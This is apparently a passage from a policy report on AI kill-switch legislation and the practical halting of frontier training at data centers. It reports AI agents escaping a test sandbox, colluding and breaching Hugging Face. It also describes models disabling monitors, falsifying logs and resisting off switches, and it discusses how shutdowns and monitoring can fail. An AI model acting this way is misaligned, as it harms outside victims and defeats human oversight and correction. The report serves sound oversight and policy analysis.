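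The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but asking would not suspend the order. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

After a company confirmed that it had complied with an order, the department would have to verify this by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This would give federal officials a reason to enter a company's premises, which existing AI law does not give them. But it would apply only after an order, and the bill does not expressly extend it to a separate operator that owns the building.

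Defying an order could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, compared with up to $2 million a day for most other violations. The larger fine is not enormous for a frontier developer, since Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX come to about $100 million a day at full delivery. The Attorney General could also sue, and executives would probably fear a judge who could hold them in contempt more than the fine.

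PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, lists at least ten other House members who had signed on to the bill by 5 October and shows no roll-call vote. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### A model that misbehaves during testing

Suppose the developer at Harrow Flats tests a new model in a simulated office network before release, and the model finds the program monitoring it, disables that program and hides the evidence. If the model did this to a customer after release, the department could call it a covered incident on two grounds. But the bill counts only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), so the department apparently could not issue an order over the test.

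The exclusion sensibly avoids discouraging developers from running tests meant to provoke bad behavior. A company would run fewer of these tests if it risked a shutdown order whenever one succeeded. But the exclusion would also prevent the government from acting on what may be its best early warning.

A second obstacle is that coverage depends on a company offering "such technology" to others and earning money from it. This could mean that a company with a large enough existing product is covered for all its models. Read more narrowly, it could mean that the department would have to wait until the new model itself was on sale and had earned $500 million in a calendar year.

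Even the Hugging Face attack would be a difficult case. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that it happened during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and that one of the models was still unreleased. The department would argue that the test stopped being a test once the agents left their controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that the evaluation was still running. The definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which supports the department's argument, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

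During reinforcement learning, a model often finds ways to score well that its developers didn't intend, and someone reading the bill literally could call that pursuing an unintended goal. So the bill might cover a routine event in training while excluding an alarming one in a test. Its sponsors could fix this by naming both training and internal testing in the bill and setting a separate trigger for each.

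### California's report and the bill Newsom vetoed

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly before they began training a covered model, according to LegiPlex's summary. The bill's definition of a full shutdown included stopping training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. In 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, that mainly requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

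Newsom returned to the idea after the hacking incidents of 2026. In September he issued an order asking state agencies how to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated 16 November, proposes a stronger power than SB 1047 did, because state officials could order the halt themselves.

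UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying Anadolu Agency, describes a proposal that would let officials order a shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to pause it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and withdraw the order once the immediate danger had passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

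Unlike the federal bill's retrospective trigger, this one is forward-looking, and the California proposal also covers training directly. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language press account, companies would have to work with their cloud providers to prepare containment plans that include stopping training runs. Independent testers would regularly check that these plans worked and that a model could not resist them or copy itself to other servers. The company would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the company could not or would not. The article acknowledges that officials would struggle to disable models already running on independent servers.

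California's power would depend on where the companies are, because none of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's database is in the state. An order would often require a company in San Francisco to stop machines in Texas or Indiana. The company would object that California was governing conduct in other states. That objection might fail, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California pork law that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. But that law governed sales inside California, and a training run in Texas has less connection to the state.

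None of this is law yet. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on "real shutdown authority", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### The SAFE AI Act and other federal drafts

On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, with civil penalties for violations. It also includes a shutdown power, which Jacobs describes as "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules, so the Act would not block California's plan. In November the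 sponsors were still taking advice on the wording, which will determine whether the shutdown power covers a model in training.

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, citing Politico, describes a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated itself. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. No agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own, so a repeat of the June order would apparently be illegal.

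Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

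A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would freeze development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had its staff and rules in place, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Officials would not have to identify a dangerous run first.

| Proposal | Trigger for a halt | Who decides | Does it reach training? | Status, early December 2026 |
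|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident that has already happened | Homeland Security | Not expressly | In the House, with no recorded vote |
| California report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | State officials | Yes | Recommendations only |
| SAFE AI Act | Serious and immediate danger | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text | Outline |
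| Anthropic's draft | Imminent danger above set thresholds | A federal judge | Mainly covers release and deployment | Draft |
| Sanders–Casar bill | None; an automatic freeze | Congress | Yes | Faces long odds in Congress |

### Arguments over shutdown authority

Vague triggers could leave officials and companies arguing for days over what counts as a "serious risk" of losing control, or whether a model had an "intention" to hide. Some drafts include numerical thresholds, such as 10 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but these are easiest to apply after the damage is done. A model still in training has usually harmed nobody, so any power to stop it must rest on a prediction. Legislators can require evidence for the prediction and independent evaluators to assess it, but they can't remove the need for judgment.

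Critics also fear that an administration would use the power against companies it disliked. The June order gives them some basis, because the same administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, and an official explained the export controls partly by a loss of trust. The official also cited unfixed vulnerabilities, so this doesn't prove bad faith. Supporters can reply that the June order is a reason to pass a statute, because officials already have a loosely constrained power and the bills would attach conditions to it. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to report every order to Congress.

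The two sides disagree most about whether a judge should rule before or after the halt. Waiting for a judge could be disastrous if a model is attacking a hospital network or copying itself to other machines. A day or two in court makes little difference if a training run has two months left. Congress could therefore require a judge's approval before officials halt a training run, but let them act first against a model already causing harm. None of the bills with an emergency power clearly makes this distinction.

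Shutting down a model in use also hurts its customers. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern about businesses that depend on these systems, and the four House members who wrote to Lutnick noted that people use the systems to find and fix security flaws. Halting training avoids most of this harm because an unfinished model has no customers.

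A kill-switch law could also give the public false assurance, because an order against a developer doesn't affect copies of a model that someone else controls, and a company's shutdown procedure may fail at the data center. Lieu, who supports such a law, says that AI companies currently have no legal obligation to be able to shut their systems down, and a law that made them build and test that ability would be an improvement even if it didn't cover every copy.

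Opponents add that halts would end the United States' lead over China. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu argues the reverse, that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers. That may be true of products, but it doesn't help a company whose training run has stopped while a rival's continues. How far a halt sets a developer back depends mostly on how long it lasts. The June order lasted 18 days. Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind frontier training grows fivefold a year, or about 8 percent in 18 days, which a developer could probably make up. The freeze in the Sanders–Casar bill could last years.

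## Carrying out a shutdown at a data center

Officials with a lawful order to stop a training run at Harrow Flats, the invented campus with 100,000 H100s, would still need someone to stop the machines. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that if an AI system escaped its deployer's control tomorrow, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut its power fast enough.

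The paper is about sites that serve models to users, which are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect than training sites. Some of its findings are therefore too pessimistic for training sites, while others apply fully.

### The six-step ladder

The paper takes its definition of loss of control from *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report. The term covers situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse and ordinary breakdowns, where officials can find an owner and order them to act.

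They arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Cutting the power comes last because it is the costliest and least precise.

1. **Detection and monitoring**, by the developer or deployer. This fails if the system hides its activity or nobody is watching closely.
2. **Voluntary network disconnection and withdrawal of credentials**, by the developer or cloud provider. This fails if the system holds accounts or passwords that no human knows about.
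3. **Shutdown of the model**, by the developer. This fails if copies are already running on machines the developer doesn't control.
4. **Shutdown of the facility**, by the data center's operator. This fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order could deal with an unwilling operator, but would take time.
5. **Compelled network disconnection**, by internet carriers, exchanges and the operator of a shared data center. This fails if officials miss even one path, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both.
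6. **Disconnection from the grid**, by the utility, grid operator or government. This fails if backup power keeps the site running, or if the system can use computers outside US jurisdiction.

The paper illustrates the ladder with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations, and runs it in rented space at a shared data center. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments that it calls consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The model's original developer can't switch the agent off because the license gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

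Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose this moderate danger because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. In the moderate case, officials would reach the sixth step only if the developer refused to act, was unable to act, had lost control of its own credentials and monitoring, or could not agree with others quickly enough that the system was out of control. These failures could easily happen together, since a capable system might deceive or threaten the people who would otherwise stop it.

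The paper lists five ways a power shutdown could fail, including difficulty locating the hardware, on-site backup power, and unsettled questions of law and responsibility. It describes the courts as the realistic route if companies refuse to act, and cutting grid power as "at best a weak backstop".

### Four ways to stop the machines

The ladder mixes warning steps with physical ones. At Harrow Flats, officials have four practical choices. The times below are rough estimates for people who are prepared and willing to act.

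| Method | Who does it | How fast | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the job in software | The developer | Seconds to minutes | Usually nothing |
| Disconnect the network | The operator, or outside carriers | Minutes inside the site, longer through several carriers | Other services on the same links |
| Power down the halls | The operator | Seconds in an emergency, hours if orderly | Everything in those halls |
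| Cut the grid supply | The utility | Seconds once someone gives the order | Everything on that supply without backup power |

OpenAI has described a working system of the first kind. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports the company's claim that its Control Room can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction. Each job registers and gets an identifier. When a job requests output from a model, the software running the model checks whether that identifier still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system marks the identifier as stopped, and the software rejects further requests. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the system stores recent permissions to handle the volume of traffic. If Control Room fails, model output stops too.

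This should be enough to halt reinforcement learning, which soon runs out of material when the model can't generate new attempts. Text-prediction training works from stored data, so it would probably need a separate control. Whoever stops either kind of job also has to keep it from restarting, because large training jobs crash often and developers commonly set up software to restart them from the latest checkpoint.

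The stop is also only a small part of the delay. OpenAI aims for its monitoring to produce an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, according to TechSpot. That is about 50 times as long as Control Room takes to carry out the stop, and somebody may then have to decide what to do. OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

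Software controls depend on the developer's cooperation. They also have to be protected from the model, since models have already tried to disable their off switches, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill*. The AI Kill Switch Act would nevertheless rely on software controls that a company would use to disable or throttle its own systems, which DW contrasts with a physical switch.

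Disconnecting Harrow Flats from the internet would cut a rogue agent off from its victims, but it might not interrupt a text-prediction training run, because the data and chips are all in the building. It could stall reinforcement learning if the model needs tools on the internet or a scoring system at another site. It would also stop anyone from sending a checkpoint out over the network, which may be reason enough to do it.

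The operator could do more by switching off the links between the chips. A training run would then stop almost immediately, because its chips could no longer pool their results. Axios notes that there is "no single plug to pull" for a powerful AI system spread over many computers, which fairly describes a served model, because its copies can work independently. A synchronized training run is more fragile, because losing a small share of its chips can stop the whole job until the software reorganizes it.

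For an orderly shutdown, the operator would have the developer stop its jobs. The operator would then shut down the servers and open the circuit breakers. The cooling has to keep running for a while because heat can damage equipment even after the computing slows, according to the online guide KubeDojo. Some data halls have an emergency power-off button, mainly to protect firefighters, that disconnects the servers from the grid and the batteries. Pressing it is faster but could damage hardware, and the training run would lose any work since its last checkpoint.

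At Harrow Flats, the operator could spare the hospital group's servers by switching off only the developer's two buildings, but would need staff who know the wiring. At Colossus 2, which has three known users, officials would first have to find out which halls each one uses. Some of the work there might be military. *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the Defense Department called a gas-powered xAI data center critical to national security.

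### Backup power

Engineers design data centers to keep running when the grid fails. Batteries power the servers for the short time the generators take to start, and the generators can then run as long as they have fuel. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, has had at least three such events since 2024.

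In July 2024 a transmission line fault caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power. This took 1.5 gigawatts of demand off the grid for hours, according to ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026), a Russian press account. In summer 2025 a fire disabled a substation in Loudoun County. Data centers there ran on backup power for several days, according to state regulators cited by Gottlieb in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES*.

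The largest event came on 22 July 2026. *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (Howland, 2026) puts the lost demand at 3.8 gigawatts, a record for PJM, which operates the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states. ServerNews had earlier reported that more than 3 gigawatts of demand was lost within seconds of a line fault in Ashburn, as data centers briefly started their generators.

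PJM is considering rules that would require data centers to stay connected through brief faults, and Savalia expects mandatory rules soon (*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, 2026). Such rules would protect the grid from sudden swings, but a data center would still have its backup generators if a utility deliberately cut it off.

Fuel limits how long an operator could hold out on diesel generators. A large generator burns roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour, so the developer's 130 megawatts at Harrow Flats would need about 220,000 gallons a day, or around 24 tanker trucks, not counting cooling. Police could block the deliveries, but the training run would continue until the tanks were empty, which might take a day or two.

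Large training sites may be easier to stop this way than the Virginia events suggest. Epoch AI has observed that backup generators at the largest sites increasingly cover much less than the full load. This makes sense for training, because a developer can resume an interrupted run from a checkpoint, while customers of a served model notice an outage immediately. If Harrow Flats had generators only for its cooling and the hospital group's servers, cutting the grid supply would stop the run within minutes. Officials would have to know in advance what the generators could power, and satellite pictures of them would give only a rough idea.

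### A campus with its own turbines

A utility cannot cut power to a campus that generates all its own electricity, as Colossus 2 does according to Cleanview. Officials would have to get the operator to shut down the turbines, enter the site and do so themselves, or have a pipeline company stop the gas. Stopping the gas could work, but it would involve another company and other laws, and might affect other customers on the same pipeline. Any large batteries on the site would delay the shutdown further.

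Meta's campus in northern Louisiana, by contrast, would get its power from plants run by a utility. Entergy wants to build ten gas plants for the campus, with a combined 7.5 gigawatts, and has approval for three so far, according to The Lens' *As Entergy pushes to fast-track 10 new gas plants for Meta* (2026). The ten plants' capacity exceeds New York City's average demand. But Entergy could disconnect the campus, and only Meta's own backup equipment would then keep the servers on. A shutdown therefore depends more on who owns the turbines than on how much power the site uses.

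The federal government's emergency electricity powers are mostly unsuited to shutting down a data center. The statute behind them lets the government compel electricity supply, and a federal appeals court has read it narrowly, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). In October 2026 the Energy Department issued an order that let the grid operator PJM direct data centers to switch to backup generation if the grid ran short, as The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026) reports. By early July, PJM had already received authority to call on standby generators three times that year, according to *The Record We Won’t Know for Sixty Days* (2026), a post by kilovar1959 on a power industry blog. A data center that switched to backup generation would be off the grid, but its computers would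 keep running.

### From serving sites to training sites

Locating the hardware is only a small problem for frontier training, though officials might still struggle to identify the right halls or to learn that a run spans several campuses. They would also have fewer people to contact. Colgan and colleagues worry that forcing a disconnection means contacting many separate network companies, but at a single training campus, a cooperative operator could unplug the outside cables itself.

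Speed also matters less when shutting down an ordinary training run with weeks left. If the realistic route is through the courts, a three-day hearing would let a run with 60 days left complete only a twentieth of its remaining work, while an agent inside a hospital network could do serious damage in that time.

But an emergency can also develop quickly at a training site. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were research systems under test, so a model can do harm without being on sale. A model that has tools and internet access during reinforcement learning could in principle act against outsiders or falsify its own logs. In that case, the paper's warnings about speed and deception also apply to the training site.

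The legal and institutional problems are the same whether the site is training a model or serving one. A utility asked to disconnect a one-gigawatt customer will want to know who is giving the order and who will pay for the damage, and it will probably ask its lawyers before cutting power.

### What officials would need beforehand

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what governments would need before they could halt dangerous AI work. It grades the technical readiness of each measure from "low" (no working prototypes) to "high" (no remaining technological hurdles).

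The grades are encouraging for known sites. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centers and monitoring them continuously all get "high". Moving AI chips into a small number of declared data centers and working out which data centers need monitoring both get "medium". Chips with built-in location tracking and chips that enforce rules on their own use get "low".

The paper also gives a "high" rating to a group of data-center controls, including chip kill switches, limits on the links between chips, and identifying workloads from outside measurements. The rating seems generous for identifying workloads, since the physical tests in 2026 covered only single chips. Kill switches and link limits are closer to ordinary engineering, but someone still has to install them before an emergency.

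In an appendix on emergencies, Barnett and colleagues describe shutting down AI systems confined to data centers as "relatively technically straightforward". This is compatible with the Brown paper's pessimism, which comes largely from law, institutions and backup power. Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether a system that has spread to personal computers can be shut down at all. For that case, Vermeer (2025), in RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialized AI tools. Such extreme options are a good argument for being able to stop a system while it is still in one building.

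Officials also need to agree on what would justify a shutdown. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a method that intelligence agencies use to track warning signs of major threats. If companies and officials settled on the signs in advance, they would have less to argue about while a system was misbehaving.

Colgan and colleagues complain that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. Grid regulators have started to collect some of the information a shutdown would require. In October 2026 federal regulators approved a PJM registry of customers that use 50 megawatts or more, which will record each site's location and electricity supply, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*. A shutdown team would also need the names of people on duty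 at all hours, plans showing which breakers feed which tenant, and the capacity of the backup generators.

The same regulators rejected a PJM plan that would have let some large customers connect without bringing matching new generating capacity if they accepted power cuts ahead of grid emergencies. They did so partly because the plan would intrude on the states' authority over retail rates. Cutting a data center's power because of an AI model is unlikely to be legally simpler than cutting it to prevent a blackout.

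### Shutdown drills

No company or government appears to have publicly reported a drill in which it powered down an AI data center, or stopped a frontier training run, on a simulated emergency order. Operators routinely rehearse losing grid power, but only to confirm that the computers stay on.

The published proposals for drills concern AI agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells agents to stop and checks that they can no longer reach any systems. It also recommends testing agents in teams, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests withdrawing an agent's permissions halfway through a set of harmless tasks, then independently checking that queued actions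 and delegated tasks have also stopped.

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 is the closest thing to a real test of shutting down training. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. This shows that a frontier developer can stop its own training when it chooses to. It provides little evidence about how quickly the company could respond to an outside order, or what an operator would do if the developer refused.

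A drill at Harrow Flats need not be expensive. The ministry could phone the operator without warning, ask it to shut down one hall, and time the shutdown. It would then try to restart the job to see whether the block holds. But it could not rely on its half-hourly meter readings to confirm that the hall was off, since a reading of zero could mean that the computers are off or running on diesel.

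## What halting one site would and would not stop

If officials lawfully order a training site to halt and the operator obeys, how much the halt achieves depends on the officials' goal. They may want to keep a company from finishing a particular model, stop a finished model from doing harm, slow one company down, or slow the whole field.

Halting one site is most useful while it is still training a model. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Halting that site during training would have interrupted the run. Halting it now would do little to stop Astra from being used, because OpenAI has finished the model and any site with a copy of the weights and a modest number of chips can run it.

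How much a halt at one site would slow a company depends on what other sites the company can use. The halt would hardly slow the field as a whole, since at least five other sites are large enough for a leading training run.

### What is left after a halt

A halted run leaves checkpoints behind. A checkpoint is usually several times larger than the finished model, because the training software also saves a running record of recent adjustments to each weight. If the weights take up one terabyte, the checkpoint might be seven, and a ten-gigabit link could carry it to another site in about an hour and a half. Developers also have an ordinary reason to keep copies elsewhere, since a fire could otherwise destroy months of work.

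Even a company searching its own systems can miss a copy. In July 2026 OpenAI tried to lock down the family of research models mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI writes that staff had reported all work with these models shut down, and the weights locked, by 23 July. On 29 July they found another checkpoint from the same family still in light use. OpenAI moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Outside officials would probably do worse, since OpenAI had full access to its own systems and every reason to be thorough.

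Encrypting checkpoints could help, because a stolen or forgotten checkpoint is useless without its key. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists checkpoint encryption among the restrictions OpenAI placed on Astra. But the developer normally holds the keys, so encryption protects against thieves more than against a developer that wants to continue its own run.

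Halting one site also would not stop models the company has already finished if copies are running elsewhere. Overseeing a finished model requires knowing about every running copy, and Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and monitoring that data center closely. If only one site had the weights, halting it would stop the model completely. Keeping the weights at one site seems practical for a research model with a few dozen users, but much less so for a product with millions.

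A developer that still controls all the copies can stop a model without halting any site. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it misbehaved in ways earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI then used those failures to write new tests.

Finally, halting a site would not take away what the researchers know. They could still plan the next model, though they would have fewer chips for experiments. If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a self-described first draft, estimates from the staff of the top companies that the number of people with the skills to improve AI algorithms is in the hundreds or low thousands. It proposes separate controls on their work, such as making it illegal to publish certain research.

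### The Hugging Face breach

Halting training sites might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the harm came from models under test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. Some of the AI agents escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them pass. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of this to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, an existing OpenAI model running with reduced safeguards, also took part.

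The agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Halting a training site that day would have stopped the attack only if the tests were running there. The models already existed, and other machines could have run the same tests.

A halt in late May might have prevented it. The research model was trained with reinforcement learning in May and June. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on a shared software server asking other agents for a missing file, and by 26 May agents had used a flaw in that server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. OpenAI later found that unauthorized communication between agents became more common during one run that contributed to the model. Training also rewarded some of the cheating, which OpenAI thinks may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in its tests.

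Stopping those runs in May, working out what was happening and changing the training before resuming could plausibly have prevented the breach. But a company that resumed from the latest checkpoint with the same tasks and the same leaky server would probably have ended up with much the same model. Officials would also have needed a reason to act. The evidence was in the agents' logs and messages, which power meters don't record, and the people who had seen some of it worked for OpenAI.

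OpenAI had better opportunities to intervene, and none required shutting down a site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them. On 27 June a security tool flagged odd network activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym test. The response team on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the shared server, OpenAI took it offline and over two days blocked the flaws it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by another route.

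OpenAI briefly stopped the dangerous activity just before the breach. This didn't prevent the breach because staff fixed the flaws they had found without understanding that the agents were cooperating and looking for more. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That claim comes from rerunning the monitors on old records, when staff already knew what to look for.

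The evidence about May and June also comes mainly from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that study AI risks, published their own analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their analysis therefore helps little in judging whether a halt in May would have worked.

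### How long a halt would delay a run

In an example with invented numbers, a company plans a 100-day training run on a 1,000-megawatt site, and officials halt the site on day 60. The company has a recent checkpoint and a second site of 400 megawatts, with the same chips and efficiency. The second site has 40 percent of the computing power, so the remaining 40 days of work take 100 days there. The run ends on day 160, which is 60 days late, plus the time the company needs to free the second site.

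Days late = days to free the second site + days of work left × (power of first site ÷ power of second site − 1)

This table changes one assumption at a time. It leaves out the time needed to free the second site and move the work.

| Change to the example | Days late |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| The second site has 1,000 megawatts | 0 |
| The second site has 800 megawatts | 10 |
| The second site has 200 megawatts | 160 |
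| Officials halt the first site on day 10 | 135 |
| Officials halt the first site on day 90 | 15 |
| The company has no checkpoint outside the halted site | 210 |
| Officials lift the halt after 90 days, and the run moves back | 54 |
| The order binds the company for 90 days | 90 |

The delay from halting one site depends mostly on the company's spare capacity. A company with a second campus as large as the first would lose only the time it takes to move the training run. The second site would not have to be among the world's five largest, because 400 megawatts would support nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents with chips as efficient as those at Abilene, about what a leading run in late 2026 needs.

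That second site is unlikely to be idle. The company would have to take chips from customers or other research, or rent more from a competitor, as Anthropic did from SpaceX. Outsiders can estimate the size of a company's sites, but they can't easily tell how much computing capacity the company could free in a week. Officials might therefore order a halt without knowing whether it would delay the company by ten days or five months.

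A halt on day 90 leaves so little training to do that even a much smaller site can finish it quickly. But officials may have little reason to act on day 10, because the model can't yet do anything alarming.

Control of the checkpoints matters more than most of the other changes. If officials halt the site and the only checkpoints are inside, the company must start training over. The same 400-megawatt site then needs 250 days, which raises the delay from 60 days to 210. An order covering only the chips would not secure the checkpoints, so officials would also have to freeze the storage before anyone copied the files out. They would also need to know that no earlier copy had left.

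The example may overstate the delay if research continues in the meantime. If the company's engineers found a way to do the remaining work with a quarter less computation, the second site would finish in 75 days instead of 100, and the run would be 35 days late.

### An order that binds the company

A 90-day order that applies to the whole company delays the run by 90 days, however many campuses the company has. If the order applied only to the first site, the company could do 36 of the remaining 40 days' work at the second site while the order was in force, then return to the first site and finish 54 days late.

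An order to the company could also be narrower, stopping one run and leaving the site's other tenants alone, but it would be harder to draft. If the order named a particular run, the company could start a new one from the same checkpoint under another name. If it covered all large training runs, it might stop work that nobody was worried about. Officials could instead forbid any further training from the halted run's checkpoints, including by affiliates or a buyer. They would then have to check many sites for one set of files, or trust the company to comply.

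Officials who enforce a company-wide order need to know who uses each site and for what, which they can't learn from its address. A company determined to evade the order might also move the work somewhere officials are not watching. Both problems weaken the case for relying on known sites.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. Both pauses applied to particular kinds of work at all of its sites, so they are better evidence about an order that binds a whole company than about a halt at one campus.

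Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each type of work separately. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause in reinforcement learning was in addition to these restrictions, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

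OpenAI kept running smaller training jobs and evaluations during the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products also continued. The company kept expanding as well, announcing in *Pacing our model development*, its newsletter about the pause, that it had joined an Ohio data-center project of about 8 gigawatts.

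OpenAI says it used the time to isolate its research systems better, attack them in tests and monitor more of its models' activity. Staff who receive a top-priority alert must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not say how many days it lost. The new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers, so some of the slowdown will have continued after the pause.

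OpenAI also said on 7 August that it was slowing the release of Astra because of the model's hacking ability, and a White House official said the company had voluntarily informed the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) notes that OpenAI always meant to release Astra eventually. It did so on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement.

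OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents test results that suggest Astra is safer than its predecessor. In one test modeled on the breach, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to reach forbidden systems 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But this comparison between two different models can't show how much the delay contributed, and OpenAI did not publish results for Astra from before and after the delay. The company also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight.

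The September pause was shorter and broader. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October.

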